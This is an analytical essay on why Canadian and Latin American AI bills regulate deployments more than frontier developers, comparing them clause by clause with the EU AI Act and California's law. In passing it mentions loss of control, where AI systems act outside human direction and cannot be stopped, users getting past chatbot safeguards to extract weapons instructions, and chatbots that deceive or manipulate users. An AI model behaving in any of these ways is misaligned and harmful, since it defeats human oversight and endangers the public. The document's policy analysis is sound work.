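# Why Canadian and Latin American AI bills regulate deployments rather than frontier developers

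## The bills and the two ways of regulating AI

Since 2022, governments and legislators in Canada, Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Peru have drafted general laws on artificial intelligence that cover the whole economy rather than a single sector such as banking or medicine, as earlier rules did. Only Peru's has taken effect. Canada's bill lapsed in January 2025, and the Brazilian and Chilean bills were still before their legislatures in late 2026.

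Most of the duties in these texts begin when somebody puts an AI system to a particular use, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. The texts contain far fewer rules about frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. A general-purpose model can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into their own products. Few provisions single out frontier developers, the companies that train frontier models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The European Union and California have both written rules with these companies in mind, so a legislature that wants such rules has examples to copy.

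Why the bills took this form is a separate question from whether they should have. A legislature could leave out frontier developers for a poor reason, such as copying an old draft, and still end up with a law that suits its country.

### Deployment rules and developer rules

A deployment rule is a legal duty that begins when someone puts an AI system to a particular use or offers it to the public. Canada's Bill C-34, the Safe Social Media Act, has one for chatbots. The Saskatchewan radio station CKOM reported that the bill includes measures to lower the risk of chatbots communicating harmful content, and crisis protocols for cases involving self-harm, suicide or violence. The duty applies to the service, so a company that trained a chatbot but never offered it to anyone would have no users to protect under the bill.

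A developer rule applies earlier, once a company trains or holds a model of a certain size or capability, regardless of how the model is used. One example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025. It covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risks, and it must cover models they use only internally.

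The two kinds of rule differ in what triggers them. Who bears the duty is a separate question, and the Canadian and Brazilian bills can be misread on this point because both place duties on developers. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA) would have bound those who design or develop a "high-impact" system as well as those who run it. Brazil's Bill 2338 names developers, distributors and "applicators", the organisations that put a system to use. Chile's bill similarly lists providers, implementers, importers and distributors, according to CNN Chile's *Avanza en el Senado proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas*.

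A São Paulo software firm that sells a tool for ranking job applicants, for example, would have duties as a developer under Bill 2338, but the heavier ones would apply because employers use the tool for hiring. If the firm sold the same underlying model as a tool for writing recipes, most of those duties would no longer apply. California's rule applies only if the firm trained a model above the compute threshold, whatever the product, and a firm of this sort almost certainly did not.

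The choice of trigger affects whether the party responsible for an AI system can audit it. In the Brazilian chapter of Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the law firm Mansur Murad Advogados points out that companies increasingly build on models they buy from others. Such a company may remain legally responsible for what the system does while having little control over the model and limited access to the information needed to audit it. A rule for frontier developers puts the duty on the party that can inspect and test the model. But it doesn't protect a job applicant unfairly rejected by a small, ordinary model, and many systems that decide on credit or benefits are far from the frontier.

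### The two layers of the EU AI Act

People on all sides of the debate measure the Canadian and Latin American bills against the AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024. The Act contains both kinds of rule, or something close to both.

The first layer sorts AI systems by use. The Act bans a short list of practices outright, such as social scoring, which means rating people on their general conduct and treating them worse for it. A system can be high-risk because it is a safety component of a product that EU law already regulates, such as a medical device, or because its purpose falls in a listed area, such as hiring, education, credit, policing or migration control. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, document the system, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. The organisation that uses the system has lighter duties. For chatbots and deepfakes, the Act mostly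 requires disclosure, and it leaves nearly everything else alone.

The second layer applies to general-purpose models themselves. Providers must write technical documentation, inform the companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, with some relief for open-source models. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave, assess and reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

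The EU Act defines "systemic risk" differently from other texts, as a risk specific to the most advanced capabilities of general-purpose models that significantly affects the EU market because of a model's reach or its foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, rights or society. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (single arithmetic steps). The European Commission can also designate models below that threshold. The duties for models with systemic risk have applied since August 2025.

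The second layer is a hybrid of the two approaches. Its duties fall on companies that put a model on the European market, so a laboratory that kept its model out of Europe would mostly avoid them. But the duties get heavier as the model's capability, estimated from compute, increases, and they don't depend on any particular use. For comparison with the American texts, this layer belongs with the developer rules.

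The second layer was not in the Commission's original 2021 proposal. EU legislators added it during the negotiations, so a country that says it followed Europe may have followed only the first layer.

### What counts as a rule about frontier risk

Four issues show whether a law addresses the dangers people associate with frontier models. Each is easily confused with a similar, more familiar issue in the use-based part of a bill.

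Loss of control means that AI systems act outside human direction and people cannot correct or stop them. Many AI laws contain clauses on human oversight, but these don't necessarily address loss of control. For example, a rule that a bank employee must be able to overturn an automated loan refusal keeps a person in charge of that decision, but it depends on the system staying where the bank installed it and stopping when the bank switches it off.

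Weapons uplift means help from a model that makes someone more able to build or use biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. It concerns what a private person could get from a model that anyone can rent or download. This is separate from a ban on autonomous weapons, which governs what a state's forces may field.

A capability threshold is the level of dangerous ability at which extra duties begin. Legislators often write it as an amount of training compute instead, because developers know before training starts roughly how much compute they will use, but may discover dangerous abilities only in testing. Compute is a crude proxy, and a number fixed in a statute becomes less accurate as training methods improve and later models reach the same ability with less compute. The risk classes in a use-based law are also thresholds of a kind, but a hiring tool is classed as high-risk because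 of what employers do with it, however weak its underlying model.

Model evaluation is testing a model for dangerous abilities or behaviour, before or after release. Evaluating a frontier model means finding out what it could do, whoever uses it, including things its developer never intended. Checking a hiring tool for bias is also a valuable kind of testing, but its purpose is to find out whether a product does its job fairly.

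### The texts and their status in December 2026

| Country | Text | Start | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | AIDA (part of Bill C-27) | June 2022 | Lapsed January 2025 |
| Canada | Bill C-34, online safety and chatbots | 10 June 2026 | Commons heritage committee |
| Canada | Bill C-36, privacy | 15 June 2026 | Introduced in the Commons |
| Brazil | Bill 2338 (PL 2338/2023) | May 2023 | Passed by Senate December 2024; in the Chamber of Deputies |
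| Brazil | PL 6237/2025, from the executive | December 2025 | Attached to Bill 2338 |
| Chile | Bill 16821-19 | May 2024 | Approved in principle by a Senate committee, November 2026 |
| Colombia | Bill 043/2025 | July 2025 | Needed a first debate by June 2026 to stay alive |
| Peru | Law 31814 and its regulation | July 2023; September 2025 | In force |
| El Salvador | AI promotion law | February 2025 | In force |

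Peru's Congress acted first, passing Law 31814 in 2023 as a short statute to promote the use of AI for economic and social development. Most of the law's practical content came only with the regulation of September 2025, which bans some uses, classes others as high-risk and phases in its duties. El Salvador's law of February 2025 also promotes AI and creates a national AI agency, but its main purpose is to attract developers.

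Colombia's science and technology ministries filed Bill 043/2025, which uses European-style risk classes, in the Senate in late July 2025. Under Colombia's constitution, an unfinished bill can carry over into a second legislative year only if one chamber has given it a first debate, and it cannot carry over into a third. Bill 043 therefore lapsed on 20 June 2026 if it had not had that debate. Otherwise, it must pass by June 2027.

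#### Canada

AIDA was part of Bill C-27, which would also have rewritten privacy law. The bill died in committee on 6 January 2025, when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament, ending the session and all unfinished government bills. The act would have required record-keeping, transparency and monitoring for high-impact systems, as Osman reported in *Solomon says new laws will address Canada's AI trust deficit* (2026). Evan Solomon, the AI minister, has promised not to bring it back. A voluntary code with similar provisions remains in place, with about 46 signatories, including Cohere and IBM.

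On 4 June 2026 Mark Carney's government released a national strategy, "AI for All". The five-year plan has six pillars and announces no new omnibus AI statute, according to Fasken's *Canada's National AI Strategy* (2026). Lawyers whom Mach interviewed for *Artificial Intelligence and Data Act replacement unlikely under new national AI strategy* (2026) expected safeguards to arrive piecemeal through other laws. One of them, Max Jarvie, noted that the plan covers harms such as deepfakes and misinformation in much more detail than how companies develop AI. According to the strategy, half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity.

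The Government of Canada (2026) introduced C-34, which would impose duties on social media services as well as chatbots, on 10 June. C-36, the privacy bill, followed on 15 June and would set up a Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission, as Gowling WLG's *Ottawa tables long-awaited federal privacy reform legislation* explains. Lifshitz and Crimi's *Watch the North* puts the penalties in both bills at up to $10–20 million or 3–5 percent of worldwide revenue. Florian Martin-Bariteau, a law professor at the University of Ottawa, told Osman that the government would need at least 18 months after C-34 passes to create the regulator, and that Ottawa had yet to explain how it would regulate AI tools themselves.

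The House of Commons debated C-34 in October and sent it to the heritage committee, which planned at least 16 hours of hearings starting the week of 16 November. Law professor Michael Geist's *Has the Government Read Its Own Bill?* (2026) describes a debate about the ban on social media accounts for under-16s, age verification and the many questions left to later regulations. Marc Miller, the culture minister, defended the bill before the committee around the end of November. MediaPolicy.ca's *The Safe Social Media Act is primed for amendments* (2026) predicts changes to the bill.

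#### Brazil

Rodrigo Pacheco, then president of the Senate, introduced Bill 2338 in May 2023. The Senate approved it unanimously on 10 December 2024. It sent the bill to the Chamber of Deputies on 17 March 2025 (Senado Federal, *Projeto de Lei n° 2338, de 2023*). A special committee there held 12 public hearings between 20 May and 30 September 2025 (Data Privacy Brasil, 2025).

In December 2025 Brazil's executive added its own bill, PL 6237/2025. It would create a national system for AI governance, coordinated by the data protection authority, the ANPD, while sector regulators would keep authority over their own fields. The constitution reserves bills on the structure of federal agencies to the president, so a bill that began in the Senate was a weak legal basis for a new regulator. Congress has considered the two bills together since March 2026.

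A vote then seemed close. Hugo Motta, the Chamber's president, agreed a timetable with Aguinaldo Ribeiro, the rapporteur responsible for the committee's report. The final opinion was due on 19 May 2026 and the plenary vote on 27 May, but both dates passed without result. TozziniFreire's *Without A Legal Framework, ANPD And Sectoral Regulators Advance AI Regulation* (2026) attributes the delay to political deadlock, disagreement over sensitive provisions and the electoral calendar. On 9 June Motta told reporters that the report was unfinished and that he still had to talk to the Senate, according to Lins's *Motta adia votação da regulamentação da IA e aguarda acordo com Senado* (2026). By mid-July Congress had postponed the vote until after the October elections, according to Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026).

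On 1 October the bill was in the Chamber with 37 other proposals attached to it, by the count in Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). It was still there in early November, when Caldero wrote about its copyright rules in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* (2026). The delay matters because the open points listed by Chambers include three that determine how far the bill reaches developers: risk classification, the treatment of generative models and the division of duties along the supply chain.

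Brazilian regulators have already made rules for AI deployments without a general AI law. TozziniFreire describes a resolution of the Federal Council of Medicine, due to take effect on 26 August 2026, that forbids AI systems from communicating a diagnosis directly to a patient. The electoral court restricts certain new AI-generated content from 72 hours before a vote until 24 hours after it.

#### Chile

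Chilean President Gabriel Boric's government sent its bill to Congress in May 2024, and legislators merged it with an earlier motion from the Chamber of Deputies. *Ley de inteligencia artificial* (2025), a paper from the Universidad Católica's public policy centre, describes the bill's aim as a legal framework for the uses of AI systems. The bill sets four risk levels, bans social scoring and allows fines of up to 20,000 monthly tax units, or about US$1.5 million. The Senate says the EU AI Act inspired the bill.

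José Antonio Kast's government, in office since March 2026, wants a different law. Its science minister, Ximena Lincolao, called the Boric text "incongruous" and announced a complete replacement that draws on the United States and Singapore, T13's *El radical cambio que prepara Kast al proyecto de ley* (2026) reported on 30 August. By early November the finance ministry, the ministry that manages relations with Congress and the president's advisers had all raised objections to the replacement, some of them to a tax break allowing technology firms 100 percent accelerated depreciation, according to Cooperativa's *"Pasada de máquina" de Lincolao a la ley de IA* (2026).

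The Senate's committee on science and the future waited for the government's text, but it did not arrive. In November the committee unanimously approved the idea of legislating, the first of two steps in a Chilean chamber, and cleared the bill for the floor. It set 4 December as the provisional deadline for amendments, and CNN Chile reported that the ministry was expected to present its own proposal by then. The Chilean bill remains the European-style text until senators vote to replace it.

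## What the bills say about frontier models and what they leave out

Deployment triggers the duties in these bills, as the usual description of them suggests, but frontier developers would still have some obligations. The Canadian government's 2023 amendments to AIDA and the Brazilian Senate's version of Bill 2338 both include duties to assess general-purpose models before release. No text is known to contain a rule against loss of control, set a threshold of capability or training compute, or mention weapons uplift by name, although a few general clauses could cover weapons uplift.

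In the table, "none reported" means that published accounts of a bill mention no such rule.

| Text | Loss of control | Weapons uplift | Capability threshold | Model evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA as introduced, 2022 | No rule; minister could stop a dangerous high-impact system (s. 17) | Not named; offence for systems likely to cause serious harm (s. 39) | None; regulations to define "high-impact" (s. 5) | None for dangerous abilities; risk measures for high-impact systems (ss. 8–9) |
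| AIDA with November 2023 amendments | Human oversight of general-purpose systems (ss. 7(1)(e), 8.2(1)(d)) | Not named; duty to assess foreseeable harmful uses (s. 7(1)(b)) | None; regulations could create tiers (s. 37.1) | Impact assessment, tests of safeguards and outside check before release (s. 7(1)) |
| Bill 2338, Senate text | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Not named; ban on autonomous weapons (Art. 13) | No capability or compute level; "systemic risk" depends on effects on rights (Art. 4) | Preliminary assessment (Art. 29); documented tests if systemic risk (Art. 30) |
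| PL 6237/2025 | None reported | Criterion of systemic cybersecurity harm | None reported | None reported |
| Chile, 16821-19 as introduced | Human oversight (Arts. 4, 8(f)); withdrawal of non-compliant systems (Art. 9) | None | None; classes by use (Art. 5) | Risk management for high-risk systems (Art. 8(a)); pre-market research exempt (Art. 2) |
| Chile, earlier bill 15869-19 | Off button for high-risk systems (Art. 9(7)) | None | None; every AI system needs authorisation (Art. 6) | State commission may test any system (Art. 7) |
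| Colombia, 043/2025 | None reported | None reported | None reported; four risk classes | Certification by a national authority |
| Peru, Law 31814 and Supreme Decree 115-2025-PCM | Human oversight of high-risk systems | Not named; ban on autonomous lethal capacity in civilian settings | None | None for dangerous abilities |
| Canada, C-34 | None; covers deceptive and manipulative chatbots | Partly, in the definition of terrorism content | None | Risk assessments in published safety plans |

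### AIDA before and after the 2023 amendments

As first introduced, AIDA attached most of its duties to high-impact systems and left the criteria for that label to later regulations. The bill required whoever was responsible for such a system to identify and reduce the risks of harm or biased output, and to monitor whether the measures worked. A company training a frontier model could not have told from the bill whether these duties applied to it.

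The original text did cover development, though. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) sets out the old and new wording together. Under the old wording, the people responsible for a system included those who designed or developed it in the course of trade. They had to notify the minister if use of a high-impact system resulted in material harm or was likely to (s. 12). If regulations had classed frontier models as high-impact, an alarming internal test might have triggered that duty before release. This is speculative, since the government never wrote the regulations.

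The bill defined harm as physical or psychological harm, property damage, or economic loss suffered by an individual. This would cover the injuries in a mass-casualty attack, but the definition did not separately cover damage to a society or its institutions. The law firm Blakes noted that the bill also created a new offence of making available or using a system likely to cause serious harm. However, a developer who released such a system would commit the offence only if the harm then occurred.

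In November 2023 François-Philippe Champagne, then the industry minister, sent a Commons committee a long set of amendments. The package from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (2023) created a new category, the general-purpose system, meaning one designed for use, or for adaptation to use, in many fields and for many purposes, including some that its developers had not contemplated. Before such a system first became available in Canadian interprovincial or international trade, the person making it available would have had to:

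- assess the adverse impacts of any reasonably foreseeable use;
- put in place measures against the resulting risks of harm or biased output, and test whether they worked;
- build in features for human oversight;
- write a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks;
- make best efforts to let the public recognise AI-generated output;
- have a qualified third party assess compliance with all of this.

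These duties fall on developers and apply before anyone puts the system to a specific use. They come close to requiring model evaluation, but section 7 requires tests only of the safeguards. A developer would have to check whether a filter stops requests for help with a pathogen only if it had already decided that such requests were a foreseeable risk. The section does not require developers to search for unsuspected dangerous abilities. The third party would assess whether the developer had followed the steps, but would not have to test the model independently.

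After release, whoever ran a general-purpose system would also have had to investigate any reasonable suspicion that its use had caused serious harm, or that its safeguards were not effective against a risk of serious harm. If the suspicion proved correct, the operator would have had to shut the system down until it had better safeguards, and report to a new AI and Data Commissioner (s. 8.2). This may have been the most demanding clause in the package for a frontier developer, because users regularly find ways around the safeguards on public models. A working method for extracting weapons instructions would arguably have triggered these duties before anyone was hurt.

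The Commissioner could also have tested a system or model during an audit if there were reasonable grounds to suspect a breach (s. 15). The minister could have ordered a general-purpose system off the market if it posed a serious risk of imminent and serious harm (s. 17). Such an order is useful against a company that refuses to withdraw a dangerous product, but it does little about loss of control because it works only if the company can still stop the system.

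The same package also moved AIDA away from regulating developers. A new section 5.1 limited the act to systems and models that someone had made available or was using in trade. The department explained that companies would not need to demonstrate compliance during research and development. A laboratory could therefore train a model of any capability and study it privately without having any duties under the act. The amendments also deleted the definitions in section 5 that had extended those duties to design and development, although the act's statement of purpose still mentioned both (s. 4).

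The new category did not single out frontier models either. Its test is breadth of purpose, so it would cover a start-up's small drafting-and-translation model as well as the strongest model in the world. Section 37.1 would have let the government write different requirements for distinct types of general-purpose system, so a later cabinet could have added a capability threshold by regulation. The department's explanation gives no sign that it planned one. The explanation refers to "societal-scale risks", but its example is undetectable synthetic content and the resulting disinformation. The most specific of the new duties is about labelling AI output. The department's account of general-purpose systems does not mention weapons or loss of control.

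### General-purpose AI in the Brazilian bills

Besides its better-known lists of banned and high-risk uses, Bill 2338 has a section on general-purpose and generative AI. The developer of such a system must make a preliminary assessment of its expected level of risk, including any systemic risk (Art. 29). Before putting a model that poses systemic risk on the market, the developer must also describe the model, document the tests and analyses used to find and manage reasonably foreseeable risks, and record the risks that remain (Art. 30). A developer that offers its model to other companies through a programming interface must cooperate with them so that they can reduce risks and respect the rights in the bill (Art. 31).

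The structure resembles the second layer of the EU AI Act, but Bill 2338 defines systemic risk differently, as the potential adverse effects of a general-purpose and generative system with a significant impact on individual and social fundamental rights. Unlike the European definition, it does not list health, safety and security alongside rights, refer to advanced capabilities or presume systemic risk based on compute. A mediocre model that millions of people use could therefore pose systemic risk under the bill if it discriminated widely, while a far stronger model with few users might not.

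Brazil's constitution protects life and security as fundamental rights, so a lawyer could reasonably argue that a model which helps someone build a biological weapon has a significant potential impact on them and so meets the definition. But a regulator would have to accept that reading, and nothing in the definition suggests it. Brasil de Fato (2024) reported at the time of the Senate vote that the data protection authority would supervise the new governance system, whose members would be state bodies, self-regulatory organisations and specialists. That authority mainly handles personal data, so it would probably start with privacy and discrimination.

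Like the amended AIDA, Bill 2338 exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. Most of its duties for systemic-risk models are to document. A developer that recorded a serious remaining risk would comply with that part of Article 30, and the article doesn't set a level of risk at which the developer must withhold the model.

PL 6237/2025, the executive's companion bill, is known to address frontier risk in only one place, a criterion of systemic harm to cybersecurity. A model that finds and exploits software flaws at scale could meet this criterion, which is the closest the Brazilian texts come to covering the cyber part of weapons uplift. However, the criterion is only a factor for an authority to consider, and a further rule would be needed to require developers to test for this ability.

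### Why a ban on autonomous weapons does not cover weapons uplift

Bill 2338 prohibits AI in autonomous weapons, and Peru's regulation prohibits autonomous lethal capacity in civilian settings. Both still lack a provision on weapons uplift, where a model helps someone develop a weapon.

An autonomous weapon uses AI software to select and attack a target without a person deciding to, and the ban applies to whoever builds or uses the system for that purpose. The software may be quite modest. For example, a drone can recognise vehicles with a small vision model that would be useless for culturing a virus.

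In weapons uplift, an AI model helps someone make a weapon, which may contain no AI. For example, someone could ask a language model why a batch of a toxin keeps failing, get a good answer and make the toxin by hand. The model's developer has not built a weapon and has probably forbidden this use in its terms of service, so a ban on autonomous weapons requires nothing of it. A rule on weapons uplift would require the developer to test whether the model can give such help and to add safeguards if it can. The developer could break that rule by skipping the tests, even if nobody attempted an attack.

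Brazil's ban on autonomous weapons is also limited, because the bill excludes systems developed and used solely for national defence. Armed forces are the most likely users of these weapons, so the ban would mostly apply to police, private security firms and criminals.

### Chile's two bills

The government bill of May 2024, Ministerio Secretaría General de la Presidencia's *Proyecto de ley de inteligencia artificial* (2024), classifies AI by use. It prohibits seven categories, including subliminal manipulation and the indiscriminate scraping of facial images. High-risk systems must have risk management, logs, human oversight and adequate security. Systems that may deceive or mislead the people they interact with face a mild transparency duty, and all other systems are classed as "without evident risk". The bill has no separate category for general-purpose models.

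A few provisions could still affect a frontier developer. Under one of the bill's principles, systems should resist attempts by third parties to alter their use for illicit ends (Art. 4), which describes fairly well a user getting a chatbot to bypass its safeguards. Human oversight of high-risk systems must take account of reasonably foreseeable misuse as well as intended use (Art. 8(f)). If a system causes a death or seriously disrupts critical infrastructure, anyone may report it to the data protection agency (Art. 13).

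The exemptions in Article 2 remove much of this. They cover research, testing and development before a system goes on the market, except for tests in real-world conditions. They also cover AI components under free and open-source licences, unless a provider sells them or puts them into service as part of a high-risk system. A developer that published a powerful model under such a licence could therefore fall largely outside the bill, even though it could not recall the copies if the model later proved dangerous.

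The drafters knew about rules aimed at frontier companies. The message accompanying the bill describes the voluntary commitments that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made to the US government in July 2023, including outside testing of their systems and sharing information about risks with governments. It presents them as an example of American self-regulation, but the bill has no equivalent.

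CADE's *Chile’s Artificial Intelligence Regulation Bill Advances to the Senate* describes the merged bill that the Chamber of Deputies sent to the Senate. It is much shorter, at 18 permanent articles, and focuses even more clearly on uses. The first article of the government's bill gave the law the purpose of promoting AI that respects rights. In the Chamber's version, which *Ley de inteligencia artificial* quotes, the law's object is "to regulate the uses" of AI systems. That paper's list of the subjects in the shortened text does not include general-purpose models.

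The same paper criticises the bill for ignoring the workings of foundation models, the large models on which other products run. It argues that nobody can sort a general-purpose model by function, because the model has no single function. A witness at the Chamber's hearings similarly said that multipurpose systems complicate any classification by risk. This criticism of the bill's method seems right, but the paper doesn't call for a frontier rule. It recommends regulating applications sector by sector, with basic technical standards for how developers build models, and cites with approval the view that models are not dangerous in themselves.

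The earlier bill, 15869-19, is the exception among these texts. Deputy Tomás Lagomarsino and other members of the Chamber introduced it in April 2023 and based it on the European Commission's 2021 proposal for the EU AI Act. The bill, *Proyecto de ley que regula los sistemas de inteligencia artificial* (Lagomarsino Guzmán, 2023), would have required every developer, provider and user to obtain authorisation from a national commission before starting to develop, sell, distribute or use an AI system in Chile (Art. 6). The commission had 60 days to approve the application, reject it or ask for changes. It could run its own tests by feeding the system data and putting it in particular situations (Art. 7). Certificates lasted five years, and a substantial modification required a new application.

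High-risk systems would have needed a dedicated button to start, interrupt and switch them off (Art. 9). After a serious incident, the commission would have suspended the system's development as well as its use, then taken up to 15 days to decide whether to withdraw the authorisation (Art. 11). Developing a system of unacceptable risk would have carried a prison sentence of five to ten years.

No other text in the group, and few laws anywhere, would have required official permission before training began. The bill's definition of AI included statistical methods and Bayesian estimation, so the rule would have applied to almost every Chilean programmer, and a university department would have needed a certificate for fairly ordinary data analysis. A commission made up of the science minister, as chair, and six unpaid members would have handled all the applications. The rule would not have applied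 to the training runs that worry people most, because it covered development "in Chilean territory", where no frontier developer trains its models. A foreign developer would have needed permission only to bring the finished product to Chile. The government's 2024 bill had no such procedure.

### Colombia and Peru

Colombia's bill follows the risk-class pattern, sorting systems into prohibited, high, medium and low risk. According to El Cronista, a national AI authority led by the science ministry would certify and monitor systems and set standards. Certification could develop into model evaluation if the authority wrote standards for dangerous abilities. But in a risk-class scheme, certifiers would more naturally check that a product is safe and fair for its stated purpose.

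Peru's regulation, the only one of these texts in force, places duties on those who develop or implement AI systems but has no separate duties for general-purpose models. The usual description of these laws, that they regulate deployments rather than frontier developers, fits Peru best.

### Chatbots in Canada's C-34

C-34 is the least like a general AI law, but it contains the clearest language on dangerous information. McCarthy Tétrault's *Canada's Bill C-34* (2026) reproduces the bill's definition of the harmful content that chatbot operators must guard against. The definition includes terrorism or violent extremism content, including content that provides "training, skills or expertise" so that a person may commit or facilitate such an act.

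A chatbot that told someone planning an attack how to spread a nerve agent would fit those words, so the bill contains a limited rule on weapons uplift. The rule depends on a link to terrorism or violent extremism, so it would probably miss a criminal who wanted malware for extortion, and it may miss a user who doesn't reveal why they are asking. The bill requires adequate safeguards on the service. It doesn't require tests of the underlying model, but an operator would find it hard to show that its safeguards were adequate without some testing.

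DLA Piper's *An overview of Canada's Safe Social Media Act (Bill C-34)* (2026) describes another duty that overlaps with model evaluation. Operators must submit and publish digital safety plans that assess risks, describe the measures they have taken and evaluate how well these work. They must also mitigate listed chatbot behaviours, including posing as a human or a licensed professional, encouraging suicide, and manipulating users into emotional attachment. Some of these behaviours, especially deception, also concern researchers who study loss of control, but the bill treats them as harms to the person in the conversation.

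To meet the definition of a chatbot service, a system must be capable of simulating a sustained human-like relationship, which is a test of capability but not of dangerous knowledge. It must also be on a website or in an application that the public in Canada can use, so a model available only to businesses through a programming interface would probably fall outside the definition, however capable it was. Regulations will specify which services the duties cover.

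McCarthy Tétrault's post also says that C-34 "does include" measures such as California's and New York's transparency rules for frontier models. This is probably a mistake for "does not include", since none of the duties the post describes is of that kind.

### One model under four laws

Suppose that the amended AIDA, Bill 2338, Chile's government bill and C-34 are all in force, and that a company in the United States trains a new model. Internal tests show that the model substantially helps a person trying to make a biological weapon. The company adds safeguards and releases the model online as a chat application and as an interface for businesses. A bank in Brazil uses it to help decide on loans, and a teenager in Canada starts talking to it in the evenings.

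Neither training the model nor the test result triggers a duty under any of the four bills, so the company could shelve the model at this point without telling anyone what it had found. AIDA applies only once a system is available or in use in trade. The Brazilian and Chilean bills exempt research before a product reaches the market, and C-34 applies here only if there is a chatbot service that the public can use.

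The company's first duties under AIDA arise before the planned release, when it must complete the steps in section 7 before Canadians get access. Because the company has seen its own test results, it could hardly claim that use of the model for weapons was unforeseeable, so it would have to test its safeguards against that use and bring in the third party. It would also have to include the risk in the plain-language description it publishes. AIDA would not require the company to send the results to the Commissioner before release, nor would it automatically forbid the release if the remaining risk is high.

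In Brazil, the release triggers a preliminary assessment under Article 29, which is also the company's responsibility. If the company classes a weapons risk as a systemic risk to fundamental rights, it must document its tests and the remaining risk. If it reads the definition of systemic risk narrowly and finds no other significant effect on rights, Article 30 doesn't apply, and the weapons risk, the model's most serious danger, has no further consequence under these provisions.

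In Brazil, the bank's decision to use the model creates a second set of duties, which fall on the bank as the applicator. The heavier duties apply if lending counts as access to an essential service, one of the bill's high-risk uses. Article 31 requires the company to cooperate with the bank. These duties protect the loan applicant from an unfair or unexplained refusal, and the model's capabilities in biology are irrelevant to them. AIDA does not apply to a Brazilian lender, but a Canadian bank using the model this way would be running a high-impact system, because the amendments list decisions on whether to provide services to an individual.

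Chile's bill doesn't apply in the story, since nobody has put the model on the market or used its output in Chile. If a company in Santiago subscribed, the bill would cover the US developer as a foreign provider (Art. 2). The developer's duties would then depend on how the Chilean company used the model and on a list of high-risk systems that the science ministry had yet to write. If the company used the model only for a customer-service chatbot, the likely duty would be to make clear to customers that they were talking to a machine.

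Once regulations cover the service the teenager uses, C-34 requires its operator to have child-protection features and a safety plan in place before the first conversation. In this example the operator is the company that trained the model, but if the teenager used another firm's application built on the same model, the duties would fall on that firm. If the teenager expresses an intention to commit suicide or to kill someone, the service must immediately break off the conversation and direct the teenager to a crisis service where a human is available.

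## The view that the bills were drafted too early and followed a European model

One explanation is that Canadian and Brazilian drafters settled the structure of their bills in 2022, when few people outside the industry thought a law might cover general-purpose models. The most complete draft they could consult was the European Commission's proposal of April 2021, which classed AI systems by use. On this view, they followed that proposal, as did later drafters in the region, and the resulting structure had no place for rules on frontier developers.

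The evidence that the bills copied a European model is much better than the evidence that they were drafted too early. Some people expected copying at the time. In *How EU regulation will impact the global AI market*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that Europe's AI rules were likely to spread through a "Brussels Effect", both by leading companies to change the products they sold elsewhere and by leading other governments to pass similar laws.

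### Drafting before ChatGPT

The Canadian government introduced AIDA in June 2022, more than five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. In Brazil, the Senate asked a commission of jurists to write one text to replace three earlier bills, from 2019, 2020 and 2021 (Senado Federal, *Relatório final*, 2022). The commission first met on 30 March 2022 (Senado Federal, *Ata da 1ª Reunião, Ordinária, da Comissão de Juristas*, 2022) and approved its final report on 1 December, the day after ChatGPT appeared (Senado Federal, minutes, 2022). The jurists' draft became Bill 2338 five months later.

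The jurists heard from Europeans and others. Senado Federal minutes show that the panel on risk-based regulation at their international seminar included Eike Gräf of the European Commission, Pam Dixon of the World Privacy Forum and Courtney Lang of ITI, a technology trade association. According to Inside Privacy's *Brazil's Senate Committee Publishes AI Report and Draft AI Law*, the jurists' report of over 900 pages also drew on earlier Brazilian bills, research into how OECD countries regulate AI and public comments.

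The jurists also had a Brazilian model available, but after debate they rejected it for a structure like Europe's. The Chamber of Deputies had already passed Bill 21/2020, a light statute of principles. Critics quoted by CHRGJ (2023), a human rights centre at New York University, warned that it would make Brazil "a playground for irresponsible agents", and the Senate set up the commission instead of voting on it. *The Artificial Intelligence Legislation in Brazil* (Zanatta and Rielli, 2024) reports that much of the private sector still wanted a law of principles without risk classes in 2021 and 2022. Zanatta and Rielli's organisation, Data Privacy Brasil, helped draft the jurists' text and so has an interest in defending it, but the rival bill certainly existed.

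Peru fits the timing argument poorly. Law 31814 grew from an earlier bill, but little in it could have been copied from the EU. *Regulación sobre inteligencia artificial en América Latina y el Caribe* (Gutiérrez and Hurtado, 2026) summarises a July 2026 seminar at which Gianfranco Mejía, a Peruvian academic, called it a brief, declaratory law without concrete obligations. The law also uses its own definition of AI instead of the OECD's. Peru's European-style risk classes came with the implementing regulation, which officials first published in draft in May 2024.

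### What the drafters took from Europe

The names of the risk classes show the resemblance most plainly.

| Text | Banned | Strict duties | Lower classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Unacceptable risk | High risk | Limited risk; minimal risk |
| Brazil, Bill 2338 (Senate text) | Excessive risk | High risk | Low risk |
| Chile, government bill | Unacceptable risk | High risk | Limited risk; no evident risk |
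| Colombia, Bill 043/2025 | Prohibited | High risk | Medium risk; low risk |
| Peru, 2025 regulation | Undue risk | High risk | Acceptable risk |
| Canada, AIDA with 2023 amendments | No such class | High-impact | No named class |

The EU Act, Bill 2338 and the schedule that the Canadian government proposed in 2023 also list many of the same high-risk uses, including hiring, access to essential services, biometrics, courts and policing. This is weaker evidence of European influence than it seems, because companies and public bodies were already using automated systems for these purposes, so a drafter who had never read the EU text might have listed them too. The Canadian schedule also includes moderating and ranking online content, which the final EU list does not.

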